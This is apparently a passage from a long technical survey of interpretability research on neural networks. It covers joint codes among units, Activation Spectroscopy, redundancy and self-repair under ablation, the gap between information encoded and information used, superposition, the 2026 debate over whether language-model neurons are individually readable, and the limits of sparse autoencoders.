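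*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found gates of this kind among the components that a language model uses to complete a sentence with the right name. Some behaved like AND, some like OR and some like addition. The AND gates almost always combined components with different functions. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used each attention head's output on a second, altered prompt as a baseline. (Attention heads are the parallel parts of an attention block.) They ranked the heads by the effect of removing a head's normal output, and again by the effect of adding it to the baseline run. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for a grammatical task whose prompts differed by one word, but as low as 0.15 for a task with less similar prompts. The difference between the two effects is again an interaction term, this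 time between a head and the rest of the model.

The effects of changing a group of units can be even harder to predict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reduced the model's preference for the right name less than replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task.

Measuring every pair would not be enough either, because three units can interact even when no two of them do. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, analysed a parity code with three random on-off units, in which the baseline replaces a missing unit with a random value. Unless all three units are present, the expected output is one half whatever the values of the remaining units, so the interaction between any two is zero. Some published interaction scores correctly return zero for each pair and so miss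 the code. Others divide the three-way effect among the pairs and return 1/4 or −1/4, which suggests pairwise relationships that do not exist. In general, the effect of removing a set of units is the sum of one interaction term for every non-empty subset. Six units have 63 such terms, and a whole layer has far too many to measure.

### Activation Spectroscopy

Reing and colleagues developed a method called Activation Spectroscopy to search for the subsets that matter without testing them all. It reduces each activation to +1 or −1 and treats the rest of the network as a function of these signs. Any function of n signs has a unique expansion as a weighted sum of parities,

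f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ,

where S runs over all subsets of units. The weights f̂(S) are called Fourier coefficients. Each one measures how closely the output follows the parity of a subset:

f̂(S) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ_x f(x) ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ.

If we also write the output as +1 or −1, XOR is −x₁x₂, with a coefficient of −1 for the pair and zero for each single unit. AND is −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂, so it depends on the units both separately and together. For a function of two units, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction term.

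The search adapts the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. The squared coefficients add up to a fixed total, and random samples are enough to estimate how much of that total comes from a whole family of subsets. The algorithm can therefore discard families with a small share and keep dividing the rest until only subsets with large coefficients remain.

Reing and colleagues made two changes to suit trained networks. They set the function to zero for any pattern of signs that does not occur in the data, because a network's response to impossible activations reveals little about how it normally works. They also filtered out redundant subsets. Suppose a layer has five units. Unit 3 matches the output on every input in the data, unit 4 copies unit 3, unit 5 never changes, and the product of units 1 and 2 also matches the output. The parity of all five units then has as large a coefficient as unit 3 alone,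 so an unfiltered search would return a five-way code where one unit is enough. The filter rejects a unit whose sign can be predicted from units already in the subset. A unit missing from the results may therefore carry the same information as one that is included.

Reing and colleagues compared their method with others on a function of four on-off variables whose correct analysis they knew. The output is on when variables 3 and 4 are both on, or when the four values are in ascending or descending order. Switching any one variable from off to on raises or lowers the output by only 1/8 on average, so all four rank equally by the size of their average signed effect. But flipping variable 3 or 4 changes the output for 5/8 of inputs, while flipping variable 1 or 2 changes it for 3/8. Reing and colleagues took this fraction, known as a variable's influence, as its true importance.

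| Method | Network with hand-set weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 |
| Shapley values | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Single-variable ablation | 0.156 | 0.072 |
| Gradient alone | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Activation Spectroscopy | 0 | 0 |

The figures are distances from the true importance, so lower is better. Activation Spectroscopy's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because true importance here means a variable's influence, which equals the sum of the squared coefficients of every subset that contains the variable. The method's own coefficients therefore give the influence directly, while Shapley values and integrated gradients divide up an output instead of counting flips. The other methods also came much closer to the true importance on the network that had learned the function than on the hand-built one.

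A second test gives stronger evidence against the attribution scores. Reing and colleagues added a variable that was always on, and every attribution method they tried rated it as important, often as the most important, although it provided no information about the output.

Reducing activations to signs can also destroy information. Reing and colleagues found that each pattern of signs corresponded to only one vector of activations in all their experiments, but they do not know how general this is. In the cancellation pair from earlier (h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n), the two units determine the concept exactly, but predicting it from their signs is only 54 per cent accurate, no better than using unit 1 alone. The method can therefore miss a code that depends on how strongly units are active, not just on whether they are on.

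Reing and colleagues also applied the method to a RoBERTa language model further trained to recognise emotions in text. The method returned sets of up to four neurons in one layer. Ablating neurons from these sets changed the model's classification 32.4 per cent of the time, but ablating a single neuron gave a different result from ablating its group in only 0.96 per cent of cases. In one of these, ablating neuron 700 changed the emotion the model assigned to a sentence about a horror podcast, and ablating neurons 436 and 744 as well changed it back. Reing and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of a joint code. The low disagreement rate suggests that such cases are rare in that layer, although comparing only final classifications would miss interactions too small to change them.

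### Redundancy and self-repair

Redundancy is easier to find in trained networks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) identified six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer, that make a word beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". They tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-word probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the original.

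| Neurons removed | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one of the six | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

When the strongest of the six neurons is the only one left, the divergence falls from 4.56 to 0.68. Yet removing it from the full group has little effect, because the other five can compensate. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore have ranked all six as unimportant. Shilov and colleagues had already switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, so the experiment shows how the six work together but not how much more redundancy the intact model has. Not every group is this redundant. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

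*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar contrast between a single unit and a concept spread over many. One unit in its language model distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. But removing the direction in activation space that represents the distinction, which affects every unit at once, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

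Redundancy measured from activations can partly predict such results. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by how synergistic or redundant their activity is. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced performance much more than adding it to the most redundant heads or to random ones.

An ablation can also fail to change the output because later parts of the network compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small. When the model continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads contribute much of the signal for "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads, identified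 in earlier work, raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Suppose the output is the OR of two units, and a third unit is unused. When all three are on, the second and third both have an activation of 1, and ablating either one has no effect. Both can also have zero gradient. But once the first unit is removed, ablating the second turns the output off, while ablating the third still has no effect. Gong and colleagues therefore rank attention heads by how much their ablation effects grow after the main heads are removed. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared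 with 0.665 for the best attribution score computed on the intact model. The method requires already knowing which components to remove first.

Self-repair is common but incomplete. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models as they processed ordinary text. They compared the drop in the correct word's logit with the head's direct effect, the amount the head's own output adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. There was some repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the logit.

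Some of this repair involves no backup heads. Before a transformer computes its final logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the smaller number makes the remaining contributions larger. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and removing it shrinks the divisor by 2 per cent, the remaining 14.5 becomes about 14.80. The logit falls by only 0.20, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair, and they trace another part to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. Normalisation does not explain the eight backup heads, however. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, those heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance.

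When ablating a unit has no measurable effect, the unit may carry no relevant information, another unit may carry the same information, or later layers may have made up for the loss.

Some evidence suggests that single-neuron scores are still a fair first approximation. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interaction terms for 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. The terms were noisy and did not combine into a consistent correction, so the paper continues to add up single-neuron scores. But it had chosen the neurons for their high individual importance, which would tend to exclude both units of an OR gate, because ablating either one alone has no effect.

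### Information that a network encodes and information that it uses

A unit can also predict a concept perfectly without affecting the output. If later layers give the unit a weight of zero, its ablation, gradient and Shapley scores are all zero. A network can also depend on a unit that carries no information about the concept. Suppose a network uses the cancellation pair to compute c as h₁ − h₂. Setting unit 2 to zero lowers the network's accuracy from 100 to 54 per cent, although unit 2 contains only the noise n. Using ablation to measure encoding therefore leads to the same mistake as using probe weights.

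Antverg and Belinkov tested how far encoding and use coincide in multilingual BERT. They took the rankings of units described in the previous section, altered the top units while the model processed a word, and checked which word it then predicted. One way of altering them was to set them to zero. The other, which they call translation, moves each unit towards its average for the opposite value of the concept:

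hᵢ → hᵢ + αᵢ(qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z)).

Here qᵢ(z) is the unit's average activation for the attribute's current value, such as masculine, and qᵢ(z′) is its average for the other value. The coefficient αᵢ is 8 for the top-ranked unit and falls to 0 for the lowest. A successful translation changes only the intended attribute, such as by turning a masculine word into its feminine form.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, setting the 50 top-ranked units to zero made the model wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and none of the errors changed only the gender. Translating the same units produced errors 49 per cent of the time, of which 37 percentage points were the intended change and 12 were other mistakes. Across most of the languages and attributes tested, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 units to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in later layers, without increasing the error rate.

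Redundancy can explain why translating units has a much larger effect than ablating them. In the earlier pooling example, 1,000 units each predict a concept weakly. If the network decides by the sign of their sum, setting 50 units to zero raises its error rate only from 0.08 to 0.10 per cent. Moving the same 50 units by eight times the difference between their averages with and without the concept raises it to 26 per cent. Since all the units are equally important, translation shows that later layers respond to the chosen units, but not that those units are specially responsible for the concept. Translation can also push activations well beyond their usual range.

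Rankings based on probes did not predict these effects well. The Gaussian method was usually the worst guide to which units to translate, and Probeless, which ranks units by the difference between their class averages, was usually the best. But Probeless has a built-in advantage, because translation moves each unit in proportion to that same difference. Units at the bottom of the Probeless ranking hardly move, so translating them should have little effect.

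Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found a similar gap in four image-recognition networks. They sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how much more the units responded to one class of image than to others and how active they were overall. They then trained a probe on each group, and separately set the whole group to zero and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking. The probes did best with groups that responded much more, or much less, to the class than to other images, but removing most of these groups had little effect. The correct class fell furthest when the removed units were both selective for the class and highly active.

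These results do not prove that the network does not use the other selective units. A unit that responds much less to one class than to others may have an activation near zero for images of that class, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. The network's classification could still depend on that low activation. One could test this by setting the unit, on those images, to the activation it normally has for other classes.

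Removing one unit at a time can work when a network concentrates a function in one place. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested whether the network still preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". Zeroing a single unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance for only two of the units, and only when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb.

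| Subject and intervening noun | Intact network (%) | Without the "singular" unit (%) | Without the "plural" unit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, then plural | 87.2 | 54.2 | Less than 10 points lower |
| Plural, then singular | 92.0 | Less than 10 points lower | 48.0 |

Each unit matters for only one grammatical number, so averaging over sentences can hide its effect. On a mixed set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing the singular unit made little difference. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) later tested 20 trained versions of the network. Each had at least one unit whose removal significantly impaired long-distance agreement, so this dependence on single units was not an accident of one training run.

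Units other than the two number units also carried information about number. On simple sentences, ablating any single unit did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Lakretz and colleagues also trained a probe on every unit except those two, and it could still identify the subject's number for several words after the subject. Once another noun appeared, the probe predicted that noun's number instead. The network thus relied on two units to carry number over long distances, but information about number was spread across more units over short distances. A probe trained just after the subject would not have revealed the two units, and ablating them would not have removed information about number from the layer.

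### Units whose contribution depends on the output

Raising a unit's activation can also make one class more likely and another less likely, for example if its weight is 2 for the first and −1 for the second. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, tested whether this happens in the middle of a trained vision transformer, where many later computations lie between a unit and the output. Shu blended textures into the backgrounds of bird photographs, without changing the birds, and measured how much this altered the difference between the logits of two species. Shu then reduced the response of a group of 384 MLP units to the new background by 10 per cent. The table shows how this changed the average size of the background's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a logit.

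| Units weakened | American coot or brambling | Black swan or ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.3 | −10.9 |
| Group B | −7.6 | +40.5 |

Weakening group A made the background matter more to the choice between coot and brambling, so the group had been counteracting the background's effect there. Weakening the same group made the background matter less to the choice between swan and grouse. Weakening group B had the opposite effect on each choice. Shu read both choices from the same run of the network, so differences in the image or in the units' activations cannot explain why each group's effect reversed between the choices.

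The average changes were tiny, and only 97 of the 264 test images individually showed group A's pattern. The experiment tested large groups of units, so it does not show how often a single unit behaves this way. In a related test on language models, Shu made the same change inside Qwen2.5-1.5B under two ways of presenting a question. The average effect on the answer reversed, from 6.5 thousandths of a logit in one direction to 1.8 thousandths in the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, with the same answer words, the effect kept the same direction.

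An attribution score is therefore specific to a unit and a particular output, and averaging signed scores over several outputs can make a unit that affects all of them look irrelevant. Group A carries the same information about the background whichever pair of species we compare, so the change of sign reflects how later layers use that information.

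## How far neurons in language models can be read one at a time

How often language models store concepts jointly is an empirical question that researchers debated throughout 2026, mostly about MLP neurons. For several years, many researchers had avoided interpreting these neurons individually, largely because of a hypothesis called superposition.

### Four concepts in two units

Superposition means storing more concepts than there are units. Suppose a layer has only two units and must record which of four equally common topics a text is about. If each text has exactly one topic, the layer can use this code:

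| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 1 |
| Academic citations | 1 | −1 |
| Recipes | −1 | 1 |
| Film reviews | −1 | −1 |

Either unit alone always leaves two candidate topics, and both together identify the topic. Each unit carries 1 bit about the topic and the pair carries 2 bits, which is the sum of the two. A text is Korean exactly when both units are at 1, which is the AND case from earlier. Each unit carries 0.311 bits about whether the text is Korean, but the pair carries 0.811 bits, which is more than the sum.

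A later layer can still detect each topic separately. To detect Korean text, it can compute ReLU((h₁ + h₂)/2), which is 1 for Korean text and 0 for citations and recipes. For film reviews, the average is −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

The code fails when certain topics occur together. If the activations for two topics add, a Korean film review gives (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0), the same result as a recipe with academic citations or a text with none of the four topics. These failures matter little if topics are rare. If the topics occur independently, only about one text in 1,700 has two or more when each occurs in 1 per cent of texts, but 11 in 16 do when each occurs in half of all texts.

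*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found the same dependence on rarity in small trained networks. A network with two dimensions for five features learned only the two most important when the features were often active. When the features were rarely active, networks stored more features than they had dimensions, though the features interfered somewhat with each other.

### From polysemantic neurons to sparse autoencoders

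Unit 1 in the table is polysemantic, because it responds the same way to Korean text and academic citations. Real networks contain neurons that look similar. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If superposition produces such neurons, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space that involves several neurons, and researchers should look for those directions rather than single neurons.

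A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for them by approximating the layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ is the activation of feature i. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation and penalises the sum of the feature activations, so that only a few features are active on any input. For the four-topic code, an ideal SAE would learn one feature for each row of the table. Each topic would then have its own feature, and the joint encoding would be gone.

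Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The SAEs learned between 512 and 131,072 features, which were more interpretable than the neurons. In 2024, researchers applied SAEs to leading commercial models and introduced transcoders, which use a few active features to imitate an MLP block's computation from input to output.

Even in 2023, however, there was reason to doubt that superposition caused all polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues had also trained models that could not use superposition, and their neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest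 of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although the model has not stored more concepts than it has units.

### The case for single neurons

Arora and colleagues revived interest in neurons by showing that a behaviour can require relatively few of them. Their earlier comparison had used integrated gradients to choose the neurons. When they switched to RelP, an attribution method that replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, about 200 MLP neurons formed a near-perfect circuit for subject-verb agreement. Circuits built from SAE features were about equally small.

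A near-perfect circuit has to pass two tests. The model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb when Arora and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average activation, and lost almost all of it when they set the circuit itself to its average activations. The second test would have revealed backup neurons outside the circuit. But both tests treat the 200 neurons as a group, so they do not show which neurons duplicate one another or work only in combination.

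A second case study examined how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Rescaling the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected; suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. This is strong evidence that one neuron can have an identifiable effect. But the 23 neurons are only 9 per cent of those with high scores, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

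Later work often counts each neuron as two, one for each sign of its activation, because most current language models use gated MLPs. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and its activation is SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation is close to zero when g is very negative, and close to g·u when g is large and positive, so in the second case it has the same sign as u. A neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs, where it adds its output vector to the residual stream, and strongly negative on others, where it subtracts that vector. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

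Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, the human rater in Bricken and colleagues' study could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron, and an automated project at OpenAI that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

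Cammarata also argues that researchers misread the best-known examples of superposition. One was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which almost no last-layer neurons had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same amount of training data and no increase in size, 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons were easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, instead of mixing unrelated ones. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to neurons that extend step by step to related inputs. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

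The 90 per cent figure is a rough estimate from preliminary audits, and it depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes its job look broader. Counting positive and negative activations separately makes neurons look more specialised. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative has a single job on each side, but the neuron as a whole is polysemantic.

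In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Because they removed all these activations together, the weak neurons could not substitute for one another, which could have masked their importance if each had been tested singly.

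A small average rise in loss can still hide large effects on a few tokens. Suppose the original loss was 2 nats per token, so that a 2.9 per cent rise is 0.058 nats. If the entire rise fell on one token in 100, the probability the model assigns to that token would fall by a factor of about 330, while its predictions for the other 99 would not change.

Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a model simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron. The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These are demanding tests of whether a description captures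 a neuron's strongest responses.

The 95 per cent figure is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it does not. In 100,000 passages, the judge will flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but also 4,995 of the others. The neuron will therefore fire in fewer than 2 per cent of the passages the judge flags.

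Research on transcoders gives independent support for studying neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many learned features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. These features were rare in early layers but accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers.

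These neuron-like features were also the ones that transcoders learned most consistently. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most features learned by both transcoders in a pair matched individual neurons. Even with a million features, a transcoder shared only about 22,000 with its partner, close to the 20,480 neuron poles in the layer it imitated. This suggests that neurons are a real part of how the model computes, while many learned features depend on chance in the transcoder's training. The remaining features may still be meaningful, because two different sets of directions can describe the same activations equally well.

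### Model size and choice of text

The LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) wrote the main reply to Tigges and colleagues, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which pointed out that all their sparsity figures came from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many of the most active neurons each model needs to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. The table shows the results for four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

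| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the total number of neurons in the model grew 36-fold. The two sides therefore agree that activations are sparse, but explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model neuron by neuron would mean listing 286,000 neurons.

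The number of neurons per token does not show how many neurons encode a particular concept, since predicting a word can involve many concepts. Larger models may use more concepts per word. They also tend to have a lower loss, so a 2.9 per cent rise is smaller in absolute terms and may require keeping more neurons. The count is a better argument against reading a whole model neuron by neuron than against the claim that each neuron has a short description.

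A more direct challenge is that expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting of the tokens. If the same is true of other models, a neuron's description is complete only if it includes which tokens reach its expert. This had not yet been checked in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

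testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues came from. The post suggests testing the same methods on gibberish, jailbreak prompts, system prompts and invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Failures are particularly important in such cases, because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

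A neuron can easily respond to a second concept that a sample of text doesn't include. Tigges and colleagues themselves report a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. If a neuron's second concept comes up once in a million tokens, a sample of 100,000 tokens has a 90 per cent chance of containing no example. A description that is accurate on ordinary text may therefore poorly predict what the neuron does on an unusual prompt.

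### Readable neurons that share a concept

Even a perfect description of every neuron would not show that neurons encode concepts independently. The two-unit code demonstrates this if we change only the labels:

| Old topic | New concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | Plural feminine noun | 1 | 1 |
| Academic citations | Plural masculine noun | 1 | −1 |
| Recipes | Singular feminine noun | −1 | 1 |
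| Film reviews | Singular masculine noun | −1 | −1 |

Unit 1 now detects plural nouns and unit 2 detects feminine ones. Each responds to a single, obvious category, so both would count as clean in an audit like Cammarata's. But the activations are the same as before, so recognising a plural feminine noun still takes both units, and each still carries 0.311 of the 0.811 bits about whether a noun is plural and feminine. Whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends on whether people have a name for what its inputs share. Having a name doesn't change how much information the neuron carries about each concept.

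Cammarata's estimate therefore concerns how many functions each neuron has, and gives little information about how many neurons share a function. If 1,000 neurons all had the same function and no other, each would count as clean, but ablating any one of them might have no effect.

Llama 3.1 8B seems to perform addition with readable neurons that work together. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, that are enough to keep accuracy high when the layer's other neurons are set to zero. The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall periodically as the sum increases, and different groups have different periods. A neuron with a period of 10 responds identically to sums of 14, 24 and 34, so it can help determine the last digit but not the tens digit. Neurons with longer periods can distinguish these sums. Two neurons with a period of 100 matter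 for ordinary addition but not for calculations with months or weekdays, where the numbers are small. Each neuron can be described quite precisely, but the model uses several of them together to represent the answer.

Other concepts don't have even a partly dedicated neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski had Gemma 3 4B translate the Russian word for "red", they found three active polysemantic neurons in one layer, but none specifically for red. Some transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did represent red cleanly. This is a single, preliminary case, but small combinations of neurons also identify compound words.

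The same researchers ran a larger experiment on 1,500 two-word phrases. Single neurons scored very well in a standard probing test, with an average AUROC of 0.988, but the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 per cent.

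A neuron can score this well without being specific to a phrase. Suppose an on-off neuron fires on every occurrence of a phrase and on 2.4 per cent of all other tokens. Its AUROC is 0.988. But if the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the neuron fires about 2,400 times on other text for each time it fires on the phrase. This makes it useless as a detector on its own, even though it is highly informative about the phrase.

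Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against the simplest form of superposition. If unit 1 in the original four-topic code helped produce the output directly, it would promote words related to both Korean text and academic citations whenever it was at 1, and unit 2 would have to suppress the wrong ones. If models relied heavily on such codes, neurons should often promote two unrelated concepts at once, but this seems to be rare.

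However, a neuron that always contributes one clear concept may still not identify the fact behind it. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a late neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both when the model retrieves the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it retrieves the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name. The neuron's activation alone does not distinguish hacking from the Bible, so other neurons have to carry that information.

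Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but readable, because the many neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Researchers can therefore follow how a model recalls a fact without assuming that any one neuron stores it. In their second post, they report that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that examining neurons helped show how.

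### Learned features can also be joint

SAEs often divide a concept that varies continuously among several learned features, so they do not fully solve the problem. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained small SAEs on points around a circle. Each feature covered one arc, and SAEs with more features covered the circle with smaller arcs, which slightly reduced the training loss. Training can therefore favor splitting one concept into many pieces.

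Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of SAE on one layer and examined how the features responded to years. Some features represented the last digit and activated on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Within one century, a perfect detector for years ending in 7 would leave ten candidates, as would one for the 1960s, so identifying 1967 requires both.

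Days of the week and colours also formed curved arrangements in the layer's activation space, which the SAEs covered with many overlapping features. Reconstructing these arrangements took considerably more features than the dimensions they occupied. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the features carry the geometry as a group, and that interpreting them one at a time can mislead. They could partly recover such groups by looking at which features tended to fire together or exclude one another, but features that respond to several things made this unreliable.

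Besides continuous concepts, another difficulty is that SAE features may not be separate building blocks of meaning. If they were, changing one aspect of a text should mainly replace the corresponding features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this by making controlled changes to the meaning of texts and comparing the sets of SAE features active before and after. The prediction held in a toy model, but in natural text the change in the active set did not match the change in meaning.

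Some concepts need several features because a single ReLU feature is active only on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. In the original four-topic code, one such boundary can separate Korean text at (1, 1) from the other three topics. But suppose the layer also stores a fifth topic, poetry, at (0, 0), halfway between Korean text and film reviews. Any feature's score for poetry before applying ReLU is then the average of its scores for those two topics. If the score is positive for poetry, it must also be positive for at least one of them, so no single ReLU feature can isolate poetry.

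Two features can represent poetry perfectly in combination, even if neither does alone. One could be active when h₁ is below 0.5 and the other when h₁ is above −0.5. Each would respond to poetry and two other topics, but only poetry would activate both. Someone who labelled the features separately would call both polysemantic.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved general versions of these results in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. One ReLU feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates all the concept's examples from all other examples. Intersecting several features can isolate it only if no other example lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region that contains all its examples and the straight line between any two of its points. Some concepts therefore cannot be isolated this way, however many ReLU features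 are used.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how often trained SAEs rely on intersections. On artificial data, the best single ReLU feature for a concept surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.405, while the intersection of seven features scored 0.887. Some SAEs also needed several features for a concept that one feature could in principle isolate. In one of these SAEs, using three features together raised the concept's F1 score from 0.475 to 0.996. Whether a concept needs several features can therefore depend on the SAE as well as on the concept.

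The experiments also covered ten classes of image and five levels of star rating for reviews. For 13 of these 15 concepts, the best result from a ReLU SAE came from an intersection of several features. For tench, a kind of fish, using five features instead of one raised the F1 score from 0.446 to 0.768.

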